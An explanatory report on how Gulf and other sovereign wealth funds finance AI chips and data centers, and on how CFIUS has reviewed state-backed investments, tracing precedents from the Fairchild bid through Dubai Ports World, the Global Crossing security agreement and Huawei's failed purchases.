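# Sovereign Wealth Fund Financing of Frontier AI Compute and the Precedents of National Security Review

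## State money, AI computing and security review

Frontier compute is the advanced chips, data centers and power that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Governments, especially those in the Gulf, finance a growing share of it by buying stakes in companies that design or use the chips, making loans and building facilities. When their money goes into a business in the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, can examine the deal for risks to national security. President Ford established CFIUS in 1975, and it has reviewed purchases of chip and telecom companies by state-backed buyers for decades. Those cases may indicate how it will treat state money in AI.

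Much of the appeal of state capital comes from how much money AI data centers require. When OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced the Stargate project in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years. Investment in data centers in India is on course to reach $100 billion by 2027, according to *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), a briefing from the US law firm Morgan Lewis. A data center requires heavy spending before it earns anything, then brings in fairly steady income under long contracts, which suits an owner who can wait.

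A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that can invest for the long term, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, Saudi Arabia's PIF, Qatar's QIA or Singapore's Temasek. Together these funds manage trillions of dollars. They used to hold mostly listed shares and leave management to others, but Morgan Lewis finds that many now want long-term infrastructure holdings that give them control. For oil exporters, data centers are also a way to prepare for the end of oil revenue. Some funds operate at a distance from their governments and others follow state policy closely, a difference that matters to security reviewers. The broader term "state-backed investor" covers any buyer that a government owns, controls or finances, including state companies and private funds financed with state money.

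### How state money reaches compute

CFIUS can review some kinds of deal and not others, so the form the money takes matters a good deal.

A state can buy shares in an AI laboratory, a company that trains AI models, usually as one of many investors in a funding round. Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS may review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. Few funding rounds give a foreign investor that power, but since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review some minority stakes in a "TID US business", a company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. To qualify, the stake must give the investor a board seat or observer role, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in certain substantive decisions.

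Shares in a chip company come under the same rules, with less room to argue about whether the company counts. The statutory definition of critical technologies includes items under US export control for reasons of national security or regional stability, and advanced AI chips are among them.

Buying a data center operator outright is plainly a change of control, because the buyer gets the buildings, the power contracts and access to the rooms where other people's chips run. The legal classification of a data center is less settled. Morgan Lewis notes that it may count as real estate, telecom infrastructure or critical infrastructure, depending on the country, and that a property deal may face only a limited review.

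State money is harder to see when it goes through a private fund. The state becomes a limited partner, an investor who supplies money and leaves the decisions to the fund's manager, and the buyer of record may be an American firm. For years CFIUS often accepted a summary of the limited partners if they were passive and came from a range of countries. But since May 2023, according to Covington (2023), it may insist on detailed information about every limited partner, passive or not.

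CFIUS has less reach over loans and chip leases. The U.S. Code defines an investment as the acquisition of equity, including "contingent" equity, such as a loan that the lender can convert into shares. An ordinary loan gives the lender no equity, at least until the borrower defaults. Congress told the Committee to clarify in its rules that a deal arising from a default or bankruptcy can still be a covered transaction, meaning one CFIUS has legal power to review. In a chip lease, a financing company buys chips and rents them to a laboratory. A state that funds the financing company has a claim on the chips but not on the laboratory. If the financing company is a US business, though, a stake in it counts as an investment.

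A state can also build new facilities, known as greenfield investment. Because this involves no takeover of an existing US business, CFIUS's authority is mostly limited to real estate at ports or near sensitive government sites. In 2022 the Treasury concluded that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota, a decision that the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) links to several later bills in Congress. The Treasury has since added bases to the list of sites covered. CFIUS normally has no jurisdiction over a campus in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but the US government can instead use export licences to control the supply of chips.

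Finally, a state can be a customer without buying a share. It rents a large amount of computing, or promises to, and the builder can borrow against the promise. The statute has no specific rule for large customers, but it covers arrangements that the parties designed to evade review, and under the regulations a contract can confer control. It is unclear how much a builder would have to depend on one customer before that customer had control.

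One government may do several of these things at once, such as buying shares in an AI laboratory, renting it computing capacity and lending to the owner of its data centers. CFIUS may require the parties to submit side agreements with their filing, which gives it some chance of reviewing these arrangements together.

### The course of a CFIUS case

Most CFIUS cases begin with a voluntary filing. Filing is mandatory only when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and in certain deals involving critical technology. Other parties file to gain a safe harbor. Once CFIUS clears a deal, neither the Committee nor the President will normally reopen it unless someone misled the Committee or materially broke a security agreement. If the parties never submitted the deal, making it a non-notified transaction, CFIUS can review it years after closing, and the President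 can order the buyer to sell.

Parties can file either a declaration or a longer notice with CFIUS. A declaration is generally no more than five pages, and CFIUS must respond within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot decide on what they have sent. Under CFIUS's procedure, the review period for a notice starts on the business day after Treasury staff have found the notice complete and passed it to the other agencies, so the weeks that lawyers spend on drafts do not count.

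A 45-day review follows. One agency leads the case with the Treasury, and the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to analyse the threat from the buyer. If the Committee sends questions, the parties have three business days to answer unless it grants more time.

If a risk remains unresolved, the case goes to an investigation of up to 45 more days, which the Treasury can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. Under the U.S. Code, a deal that could put a U.S. business under a foreign government's control must also be investigated, even if that government is friendly, unless the Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine, at the level of secretary or deputy, that the deal will not impair national security.

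If CFIUS finds a risk it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the parties accept security conditions in return for clearance. It can also impose conditions. In both cases, CFIUS must conclude that the terms resolve the concern and be able to verify and enforce them, sometimes for many years.

Negotiations like these often run past the statutory deadline, and the parties usually respond by withdrawing the notice and filing it again. CFIUS has to approve the withdrawal, and it can set interim protections and a date for the new filing. The refiled notice then starts again at day one. The law firm HSF Kramer counted 58 notices withdrawn during investigations in 2025, of which 51 were refiled, so a withdrawal is weak evidence that a deal has been abandoned. Refiling does make the official timetable of 105 days for review, investigation and the President's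 decision misleading. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some practitioners tell companies to allow five to six months. A lapse in government funding also pauses the deadlines.

If the Committee decides that no conditions would resolve the security risk, it tells the parties, and they usually abandon the deal. If they don't, it refers the case to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision. To suspend or prohibit a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security" and must judge that other laws are not adequate to deal with the threat. The word "might" sets a low bar, and the statute bars courts from reviewing either the finding or the order.

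A company can challenge the procedure of a national security review in court. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind farm projects. Ralls sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government owed the company the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before CFIUS can impose terms on a deal or send it to the President, it needs a risk analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which it defines on its website from its regulations. Threat is the foreign person's intent and capability to impair US national security. Vulnerability is how susceptible the US business is, by its nature, to such harm. Consequence is the effect that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability. Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation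 Guidance* (2026) gives July 29, 2026 as the date the Treasury published a matrix that applies the three parts to eight common kinds of risk, from cybersecurity to technology transfer.

In a hypothetical deal, the sovereign wealth fund of a friendly Gulf state agrees to buy 60 percent of an Ohio company with three data centers. An AI laboratory trains its models in the first, a defense contractor rents space in the second, and the third is two miles from an Air Force base. The Gulf state has close commercial ties with a Chinese supplier of telecom equipment.

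The threat part of the review concerns the fund. Nothing suggests that its government wishes the United States harm, but the matrix that CFIUS published also covers a buyer whose actions "could result in" harm. A friendly owner that gives a Chinese contractor access to the building may therefore still count as a threat. The intelligence agencies would want to know how close the fund's ties to such contractors are and who sits on its board.

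Vulnerability concerns the Ohio company and differs from site to site. At the first site, the AI laboratory's most valuable asset is its model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, and technicians with access to the machines could copy it. In the matrix, this falls mainly under technology transfer. At the second site the concern is supply assurance, because the contractor needs uninterrupted service, and at the third it is proximity.

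The consequences come from combining the two: a foreign military obtains the weights, the contractor loses its computing in a crisis, or somebody uses the third site to watch the base.

CFIUS judges the buyer and the target together, so in these terms there is no general answer to whether it trusts Gulf money. The threat would be smaller if a Canadian pension fund were buying the same data centers, and most of the vulnerability would disappear if the original buyer were acquiring data centers used for video streaming.

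The matrix also lists sample remedies. For the Ohio company, CFIUS might limit the fund's influence over governance, restrict who may enter the server rooms or log in, forbid business ties with named foreign companies, require notice before any change in the contractor's service, and bring in an outside auditor. It might also decide that it need not address some of the risk, because export controls or another law already deals with it adequately. CFIUS says it may instead propose quite different terms, or skip mitigation and recommend that the President prohibit the deal.

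### What counts as precedent

CFIUS has no equivalent of court precedents, which are published decisions, with reasons, that later judges must follow or justify departing from. The law forbids CFIUS to disclose what parties file, and CFIUS interprets the ban broadly. It will not confirm whether a filing exists, what stage a case has reached, or how it ended, including whether it ended in mitigation.

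Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy*, write that there is "negligible published precedent" (Heifetz practices CFIUS law, and Grotto served on the National Security Council). But CFIUS does an internal analysis of whether it has jurisdiction over each filing, and these analyses serve as persuasive precedent for later ones. Heifetz and Grotto want CFIUS to publish these analyses without names.

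Security Debrief, a blog, carried the same proposal around the end of 2013 and explained well why it has to be limited to rulings on jurisdiction. A ruling that 12 percent of the shares and two of seven board seats amount to control does not identify the parties. A ruling on national security is useful only with its facts, and those can reveal the target. Readers who learn that it was a chemical plant fifty miles from downtown Chicago, for example, can work out which one.

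Past decisions aren't binding. In January 2025 President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel of Japan from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump had CFIUS review the same deal again, reversed the order, and allowed the purchase under a security agreement that gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel.

Precedent here means a record of what happened, which outsiders have to piece together. The firmest part is the President's orders, because the law requires a public announcement. The Congressional Research Service counted eleven prohibitions by April 2026, two of which the government ultimately did not enforce. Each order establishes that a President made the required finding about one buyer and one target, but the evidence may stay classified. None of the eleven buyers is a Gulf sovereign fund, but this does not show that such funds are welcome, because deals can also fail without an order.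 In 2024 the parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or after they refused its terms. If a Gulf fund was among them and kept quiet, it would appear in the public record only as part of that count.

Much of the other public information about CFIUS reviews comes from the companies, since the secrecy rules do not stop the parties from talking. Listed companies often tell their shareholders that CFIUS has cleared a deal, but they say less about why. The Committee may have seen no unresolved risk, thought another law covered the risk, or reached a mitigation agreement. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied, and the difference matters for chips. If CFIUS cleared a Gulf stake in a chip company partly because strict export controls already governed the chips, that clearance is weak support for a similar deal after Washington has loosened the controls.

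Published security agreements are more informative. They are more common in telecom, where the Federal Communications Commission has attached them to licences, than in CFIUS cases, where they become public only if a party discloses them. An agreement shows that the agencies once accepted particular terms for a particular risk, but not whether those terms worked.

CFIUS reports to Congress each year, and it released the latest public edition, for 2025, in August 2026 (CFIUS, 2026). The report counts filings by country and sector but does not identify individual investors. For instance, investors from the United Arab Emirates submitted 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, but that figure does not separate Mubadala from a private buyer in Dubai. A deal that the parties withdrew and refiled can be counted more than once.

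The deals filed with CFIUS are not a random sample. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within its jurisdiction, of which it reviews 300 to 500. A high clearance rate among the reviewed deals is weak evidence about those that investors dropped, or redesigned to avoid review, on their lawyers' advice.

The most reliable comparisons are between cases that differ in only one respect. If the same fund acquires one kind of asset but fails to acquire another, the type of asset probably explains the difference. If two funds bid for similar companies and only one succeeds, the buyer is the more likely explanation, provided the same administration decided both cases and neither fund offered better terms. Few pairs of cases meet these conditions. A single disclosed clearance is still useful because it shows that the US government has accepted that kind of buyer for that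 kind of asset at least once, on terms that may never become public.

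## Foreign government ownership becomes a ground for review, 1987 to 2007

CFIUS gained the power to stop deals because of a private company's bid for a chip maker. In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, the California company whose former employees had founded Intel and much of the rest of Silicon Valley. Analysts valued the deal at about $200 million. Fairchild was losing money, and its managers had gone to Japan to find a rescuer. It already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services firm Schlumberger, which had bought it in the late 1970s without opposition in Washington.

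The Reagan administration split over the sale. As the Los Angeles Times recounted in *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), the Treasury, the State Department and the White House economists wanted to let it through, while the Commerce Secretary and the trade negotiators wanted to stop it. At one CFIUS meeting, two assistant secretaries of defense took opposite positions. Much of the dispute was about trade, since American firms accused Japanese chip makers of selling below cost. The best security argument was that the merger would have left Cray Research, then the leading maker of supercomputers, dependent on a company that built rival machines. Cray bought an essential type of fast chip from both Fujitsu and Fairchild, and the National Security Agency relied on Cray's computers. CFIUS would now call Cray's dependence a problem of supply assurance.

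None of this gave the government a way to block the sale. Pentagon lawyers searched for several days and found nothing that applied outside extreme cases, and the antitrust case was weak. CFIUS could only investigate and advise, and in more than ten years it had never opposed an investment. In February 1987 its members could not agree, and it passed the question to the Cabinet without a recommendation. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige then told reporters that he opposed the deal, and within a week the companies had called it off. "These were political reasons," a Schlumberger manager said in the Los Angeles Times report *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987). National Semiconductor, an American competitor, bought Fairchild for about half of what Fujitsu had offered.

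### The power to block

Congress supplied the missing power in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment to a trade act, named for Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio. Florio later explained in the New York Sun's *Provision in the Heart of Port Case Was Designed for Japanese Threat* that he had feared the military would come to depend on the good will of Japanese chip makers. An early draft would have protected "essential commerce" as well as national security. According to Jackson's 2013 report for Congress, *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*, President Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade act partly over that phrase. Congress removed it and left "national security" undefined. Reagan then delegated the reviews to CFIUS.

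The President could now block a foreign takeover if he found credible evidence of a threat and found other laws inadequate to address it, and the law still requires both findings. In *National Security Reviews of Foreign Investment*, Yendelowitz (1991) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of Congress, how the agencies looked for such evidence. They searched export control records for the buyer's past violations and asked the intelligence services about unauthorized transfers of technology. He concluded that a case against a firm from an allied country was inherently harder to make. He also thought it unclear whether the test covered a foreign owner who withheld its best components from American competitors. That had been the main argument about Cray, so Fujitsu, which had prompted Congress to write the test, might well have passed it.

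The law also covered only mergers and acquisitions of existing businesses, a limit that still matters for data centers. GAO noted in a review that this excluded foreign investment in start-up companies.

### CATIC and MAMCO

President George H. W. Bush made the first use of the power in February 1990, against a state-owned buyer. MAMCO Manufacturing of Seattle made metal parts, mostly for a single manufacturer of civilian aircraft. Some of its machinery was subject to export controls, but the company held no classified contracts. The buyer, CATIC, was the trading company of China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry, which also produced military aircraft and missiles. CATIC completed the purchase on November 30, 1989, while CFIUS was still reviewing it, which the law allowed. Two months later Bush ordered CATIC to sell MAMCO within three months.

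Bush cited confidential information about some of CATIC's activities. In the White House's *Message to the Congress on the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export* (1990), he wrote that his action "is not a precedent for the future" for Chinese or any other investment. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that intelligence agencies had evidence that CATIC had earlier tried to buy into American firms to reach military technology, and that nothing suggested MAMCO itself had done any harm. The case therefore rested almost entirely on the buyer. State ownership was not itself a legal ground, but it tied a purchaser of civilian aircraft parts to a ministry that built missiles.

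Selling CATIC's shares in MAMCO took far longer than three months. The White House's *Order Pursuant to Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1990) let CFIUS inspect MAMCO's premises and interview its staff until a sale went through. One prospective buyer dropped out. By August the government had arranged for trustees to hold the shares so that CATIC could not refuse a reasonable offer. A year after the order, Yendelowitz reported that negotiations with another buyer were continuing.

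### Thomson-CSF and the Byrd Amendment

In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a state-owned defense electronics firm from France, a US ally, offered $300 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American company. The division earned 98 percent of its revenue from the US military. Thomson-CSF was bidding jointly with the Carlyle Group, an American investment firm. The French state wholly owned Thomson-CSF's parent company, which held 58 percent of its shares and 75 percent of the votes. The bankruptcy judge accepted the joint bid over a lower American one, partly because Thomson promised LTV $20 million if the sale failed to get security approval.

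Thomson and the Pentagon disagreed over how much control Thomson would give up. Thomson wanted a special security agreement, under which the foreign owner keeps a role in management and only approved US citizens see classified information. The Pentagon refused, according to *In Re Chateaugay Corp* (Keenan, 1996), a federal court opinion from the later dispute over the $20 million. Thomson then offered a proxy agreement, in which approved US citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights, but kept some management powers for itself. The Pentagon rejected that too and demanded a voting trust, which would have made Thomson a passive investor. Thomson refused. Time's *C'est Non!* reports that CFIUS voted on the eve of the July 4 holiday to recommend that the President reject the bid. Thomson withdrew its filing on July 6 and had to pay the $20 million.

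It was hard to establish how far the French government directed Thomson-CSF. Kelley (1992), in *Defense Industrial Security*, testified for the GAO that the French government had legal powers to intervene in the company, though there were signs that it had stayed out of daily management. He also noted that under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner usually still approves mergers and sales of major assets, and it receives regular financial reports.

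Congress acted before CFIUS had decided. *The LTV--Thomson-CSF Sale* (McLoughlin, 1992) reports that by May more than 40 senators had petitioned Bush to stop the sale and Senator Robert Byrd had introduced a bill against it. The Los Angeles Times's *House Panel Acts to Block LTV Missile Unit Sale* (1992) reported that in June a House subcommittee that writes the defense budget voted to bar the Pentagon from doing business with the missile division under French ownership. The ban would have left Thomson with almost no customers for the division's products.

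The Byrd Amendment of October 1992 required CFIUS to open a full 45-day investigation when a foreign government controlled the buyer, or the buyer acted on its behalf, and the takeover "could affect the national security of the United States". A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on purchase of United States defense contractors*, barred buyers controlled by foreign governments from acquiring certain large or highly classified defense contractors, unless the deal went through the Exon-Florio process without being blocked.

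CFIUS interpreted the amendment's second condition as letting it decide whether to investigate. GAO's *Foreign Investment* (1995) counted 174 filings between the amendment and the end of 1994. CFIUS found foreign government control in 18 of them but investigated none of those 18, because it judged the security concerns too slight.

The same GAO review shows how CFIUS judged foreign control in three cases. German state and city governments indirectly owned about a third of one buyer, and CFIUS treated their power to block certain decisions as government control even though they offered to abstain on matters concerning the US company. In the second case, two state-owned banks provided part of the financing for a South Korean firm that was buying an American chip designer and meant to move its technology to Korea. CFIUS decided that the sum was too small to amount to government control. In the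 third, a company that Singapore's finance ministry owned through a holding company sought 22.8 percent of the votes in a group buying a US defense contractor. CFIUS found no foreign control at all, so it never assessed the security risk. The Korean and Singaporean cases are the nearest early parallels to today's state loans and sovereign minority stakes, although a stake like Singapore's might now fall under the rules for noncontrolling investments that Congress added in 2018.

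### Dubai Ports World

For more than a decade, CFIUS's narrow reading of the Byrd Amendment attracted little public attention. That changed after Dubai Ports World (DP World), a port operator owned by the government of Dubai in the United Arab Emirates, agreed in late 2005 to buy the British company P&O for $6.8 billion. P&O's American subsidiary ran terminals at six major US ports and handled cargo at others. It operated at 21 ports in all along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, by Beisecker's count in *DP World and U.S. Port Security*.

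The companies approached the US government well before they had to. On November 2 CFIUS asked the intelligence agencies to assess the buyer, and it received their assessment more than a week before the formal filing on December 16. The Department of Homeland Security negotiated a letter of assurances that bound the companies to stay in otherwise voluntary customs security programs and to give the department information about their US operations on request. Baker (2006), who ran the department's review, told the Senate that he accepted the deal partly because these promises were binding.

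The other main reason was the limited role of a terminal operator. The White House (2006) defended the sale by saying that DP World would run cranes and move containers at ports owned by state and local authorities, while Customs and the Coast Guard remained in charge of security. CFIUS cleared the purchase on January 17, 2006, after the initial 30-day review. It accepted that a foreign government controlled the buyer, but saw no duty to investigate further because it had concluded that the deal could not affect national security.

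Hardly anyone outside the government noticed until February, when PSA, a rival bidder owned by Singapore's Temasek, dropped out. Two of the September 11 hijackers had been Emirati citizens, and members of both parties attacked the sale. President George W. Bush, who had learned of the approval only afterward, threatened to veto any bill against it. On February 27 Senator Susan Collins released a passage from a Coast Guard paper in which the agency wrote that intelligence gaps had prevented an overall threat assessment. The Coast Guard replied the same day that the passage came from an early analysis and that the full version had found no significant threat from the purchase itself (*Coast Guard Statement on Port Transaction Analysis*, Marine Link, 2006).

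By then DP World had asked for the 45-day investigation that CFIUS had skipped, and had agreed to keep the US business separate while it completed the rest of the takeover, as MHL News reported. The House Appropriations Committee still voted 62 to 2 on March 8 to block the deal. The next day DP World announced that it would transfer the US operations to an American owner, and in December it agreed to sell them to the insurer AIG's investment arm while keeping the rest of P&O.

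### Failed review or overruled clearance

Critics thought the review had failed. They read the Byrd Amendment as requiring an investigation of any state-owned buyer, yet CFIUS had approved this one in a month despite doubts inside the Coast Guard. They also thought the decision had been made at too low a level. Bondareff and Drewry (2006) wrote that "lower-level bureaucrats" had approved the deal without the administration's knowledge. Defenders answered that politics had overridden a careful decision. Kochems and Carafano (2006), in *Security and the Sale of Port Facilities*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, saw no apparent security problem, though they too wanted Congress to take 45 days to examine the sale.

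On the public evidence, the clearance looks sound. P&O was already foreign, the operator did not control port security, and the letter gave the government promises that it would not otherwise have had. The intelligence assessment remains classified, so outsiders cannot fully judge the decision. CFIUS did not favor Dubai by skipping the investigation, because it was applying an interpretation that it had used in all 18 government-controlled cases that the GAO counted. The critics have a stronger case on accountability. CFIUS did not bring a decision that was bound to be sensitive to the President or the leaders of Congress, who then had to defend or attack it in public with few of the facts.

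By March, a full investigation probably would not have saved the deal, since the House committee voted to block the purchase after DP World had asked for an investigation. One in January might have had a better chance, with senior officials signing the result and briefing Congress.

The clearance could not protect DP World because its safe harbor bound only the executive branch. Congress could still legislate, and it controls the federal money that ports depend on. The House had used the same kind of spending bill to threaten Thomson in 1992. A state-owned company that runs American infrastructure also needs years of cooperation from landlords, customers and local officials, who take no part in a CFIUS review.

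### The 2007 reform

Congress rewrote the process in the Foreign Investment and National Security Act (FINSA), which Bush signed in July 2007. The main change for government-controlled buyers was to make investigation the default. CFIUS had read the Byrd Amendment as requiring an investigation only if the Committee saw a possible threat. FINSA introduced today's rule, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* (2014), that CFIUS must investigate unless the Treasury and the lead agency jointly rule out harm. Only secretaries and their deputies can make that decision, which answered the complaint about junior officials.

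For state buyers, the law also directed CFIUS to consider the home country's record on nonproliferation, its cooperation against terrorism and the risk that military technology would pass through it to others. All of these factors would apply to a Gulf fund buying into computing today. National security now expressly included critical infrastructure, and ports fit that category far more easily than the older idea of a defense industrial base.

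After clearing a deal, senior officials had to certify to the leaders of Congress and the relevant committees that no security concerns remained unresolved. If the deal involved critical infrastructure, the notice also went to the senators and the representative from the target's home state and district. Congress still had no vote on individual deals, but its members no longer had to rely on news reports to learn of a clearance.

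FINSA also narrowed CFIUS's newly claimed power to reopen deals it had approved. In late 2006 CFIUS had approved the French company Alcatel's purchase of Lucent, an American telecom equipment maker, on terms that let it reopen the case if the companies materially failed to comply. Business groups protested that no clearance would ever be final. The new law let CFIUS reopen a case for a breach only if the breach was intentional and material and no other remedy was available.

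Foreign government ownership became a reason to investigate a deal and a factor to weigh, but the President's test for blocking one did not change. It still required credible evidence about what the buyer might do.

The reform also left small passive stakes largely alone, because Treasury rules exempted holdings of 10 percent or less bought solely as an investment. When the mortgage crisis weakened American banks, sovereign wealth funds put large sums into Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Jackson writes that in some cases they kept their stakes below 10 percent, apparently to avoid a review. Some members of Congress had argued that FINSA did too little about such funds, and in 2008 the funds adopted voluntary principles meant to ease such concerns.

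## Telecom owners: conditions or exclusion, 2003 to 2024

Two years before DP World bid for P&O, a company owned by the government of Singapore bought and kept control of Global Crossing, a carrier that had gone bankrupt in 2002 and whose fiber-optic network carried some US government traffic. Four US agencies accepted the sale in return for a long contract about how the new owner would run the network. The agencies reached similar agreements with other foreign-owned carriers, but later decided that no agreement could make China's state carriers acceptable. Much of the record comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses carriers.

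### Two buyers for Global Crossing

In August 2002 Hutchison, a private Hong Kong group, and ST Telemedia, which the Singapore government owned through Temasek, agreed to jointly buy 61.5 percent of Global Crossing. The bankruptcy judge and European regulators approved the sale. But the Defense Department and the FBI feared that Hutchison might have ties to the Chinese government that would compromise the 99,000-mile network, according to WilmerHale (2003), a US law firm. The firm wrote that ST Telemedia raised no real security issues.

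Hutchison offered to give four of the ten board seats to US citizens approved by the government. That did not satisfy the agencies, and Hutchison withdrew on April 30, 2003. Converge Digest's *Pentagon opposes sale* reported resistance in the Defense Department even after the withdrawal. ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half, which gave it the whole 61.5 percent for $250 million, and spent the following months negotiating terms. The FCC approved the deal on October 8 (*Global Crossing Transaction Approved*, 2003).

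The two bids come close to a controlled comparison. Both buyers wanted equal stakes in the same company under the same administration, but the private one failed and the state-owned one succeeded. Which government might stand behind a buyer seems to have mattered more than whether a government owned it. The comparison is imperfect because ST Telemedia accepted much heavier terms than the board seats Hutchison had offered, and it is unclear whether the agencies would have accepted the same terms from Hutchison.

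### What ST Telemedia signed

The companies made the contract with the FBI and the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. The FCC published it with its decision, along with its *Organizational Charts*, which trace the ownership from Temasek down to the licence holders.

ST Telemedia kept its votes and its commercial control, so these terms were lighter than the voting trust that the Pentagon had demanded from Thomson-CSF. The agencies concentrated on senior appointments. The heads of network operations, global security and human resources, along with the general counsel, all had to be resident US citizens with security clearances. Any of the four agencies could object to an appointment, and no post could stay empty for more than 90 days. These rules addressed the risk that a foreign owner would appoint its own people to posts where they could alter the network or see who was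 under surveillance. The head of human resources was presumably included because that office controls hiring.

Half of the directors ST Telemedia nominated had to be "Security Directors", US citizens who were independent of the company, held clearances and had passed the agencies' vetting. (Press accounts ten years later, such as Fierce Network's *US insisted spy team at Global Crossing*, described this as half of the whole board.) The board could not normally meet on matters related to the agreement unless a Security Director attended. If the company removed a Security Director, the removal usually took effect only after the agencies had vetted a successor.

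The screening rules covered ordinary employees who could monitor calls, look up customer records or handle surveillance orders. An outside firm had to check their background, finances and criminal record and speak to at least three references. The agencies could run their own checks and reject anyone. The rules were meant to protect against insiders recruited or planted by a foreign intelligence service, a risk that exists under any owner but grows when the owner influences hiring.

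Global Crossing had to keep its domestic network equipment in the United States and control it only from operating centers there. With a few exceptions, domestic traffic could not leave the country. The danger was that someone abroad, beyond the reach of US courts, could shut down the network or divert its traffic.

A separate clause required Global Crossing to store customers' communications, call data and billing information exclusively in the United States, where a foreign police force could not seize them. Because a government that owns a company can also ask it for data, the agreement barred Global Crossing from giving the data to any foreign government without the consent of the Justice Department or a US court, and required it to report such requests within five business days. The company also had to keep, for five years, records of its communications with ST Telemedia about security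 policy, major equipment purchases and a few other subjects.

The lawful access conditions protected the American government's own intelligence and police surveillance. All domestic traffic had to pass through a facility in the United States where agencies with legal authority could intercept it, and the staff there needed full authority to comply. Telecom Ramblings' *US installed spy-liaison team in Global Crossing* relays a Washington Post report that lawyers for the four agencies had negotiated for months to protect that ability. The agencies also worried that the owner would learn whom they were watching. The contract classed the identity of surveillance targets as "Sensitive Information" and put it in the custody of the security officer, who could not share it even with his own superiors without permission.

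The company needed a Security Director's approval before buying or upgrading routers, switches, servers or their operating systems, unless Homeland Security agreed to a simpler procedure. The contract named no forbidden suppliers. Homeland Security could also object to the company outsourcing work covered by the agreement. An owner without direct access to the network might still have steered purchases towards a supplier that would build in a back door.

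Global Crossing had to pay for an annual compliance audit by a neutral auditor approved by the agencies. The auditor could make unannounced inspections, test firewalls at random and interview employees in confidence. Government officials could visit any part of the domestic network on thirty minutes' notice.

The last main clause let the agencies reconsider the deal in case an acceptable owner later became unacceptable. If they found the terms inadequate, the companies had to negotiate new ones in good faith, and the parties were to review the whole agreement at least every 18 months. The Attorney General and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security promised not to object to the deal in CFIUS. That promise lapsed if the company broke the agreement or had misled them, if a foreign party gained more control, or if circumstances changed materially in any other way. The agencies could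 also ask the FCC to revoke the company's licences for a breach.

Because the owner was a state, one clause waived any sovereign immunity, the legal protection that can keep a foreign state and its companies out of court. ST Telemedia agreed to the waiver even though it maintained that it operated entirely separately from the Singapore government. Without it, the agencies might have been unable to enforce the contract.

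The agreement served to some extent as a template. The following year, the FCC (2004) published an agreement with almost identical opening recitals, this one with VSNL America, an Indian-owned carrier.

### Lucent, Sprint and T-Mobile

Later owners accepted versions of the same terms. Alcatel, which bought Lucent in 2006, was not a state company, but Lucent's Bell Labs did classified research for the US government, so the companies moved the sensitive work into a separate American subsidiary run by US citizens. This works when the sensitive part of a business is small and easy to separate. It would not have worked for Global Crossing, because its whole network was sensitive.

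When the Japanese company SoftBank bought 78 percent of the mobile carrier Sprint for $21.6 billion in 2013, officials were concerned more about China than Japan, because SoftBank used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its network at home. Sprint accepted a government-approved director to oversee security and gave the government a say over some of its equipment purchases. SoftBank and Sprint also promised to remove Huawei equipment from the network of Clearwire, a wireless company that Sprint was buying at the same time. This agreement led to the removal of a particular supplier, whereas the Global Crossing agreement had only set a procedure for approving equipment.

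T-Mobile US signed its national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile's majority owner is Deutsche Telekom, which was then about one-third owned by the German state. Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response* records that CFIUS approved the merger subject to that agreement. The text is not public, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from accounts of T-Mobile's violations.

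### Huawei's two failed purchases

In 2007 the American investment firm Bain Capital agreed to buy the network equipment maker 3Com for $2.2 billion, with Huawei taking 16.5 percent. Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees, but US officials suspected ties to the Chinese government and military. They were concerned about TippingPoint, a 3Com unit whose products blocked intrusions into computer networks and had customers in the Defense Department. Bain offered to sell the unit, but the parties still could not agree on terms with CFIUS. They withdrew their filing in February 2008, and the deal collapsed the next month because of Huawei's minority stake, even though Bain would have held control.

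Huawei did not file with CFIUS in its next attempt. In May 2010 it paid $2 million for some of the assets of 3Leaf Systems, a failing California start-up, and hired some of its staff. 3Leaf's technology let a group of servers work as one larger computer. CFIUS learned of the purchase after it had closed and called it in for review as a non-notified transaction. In February 2011 it told Huawei it would recommend that the President order a sale. Huawei at first said it would wait for the President's decision, but within days it agreed to sell the assets.

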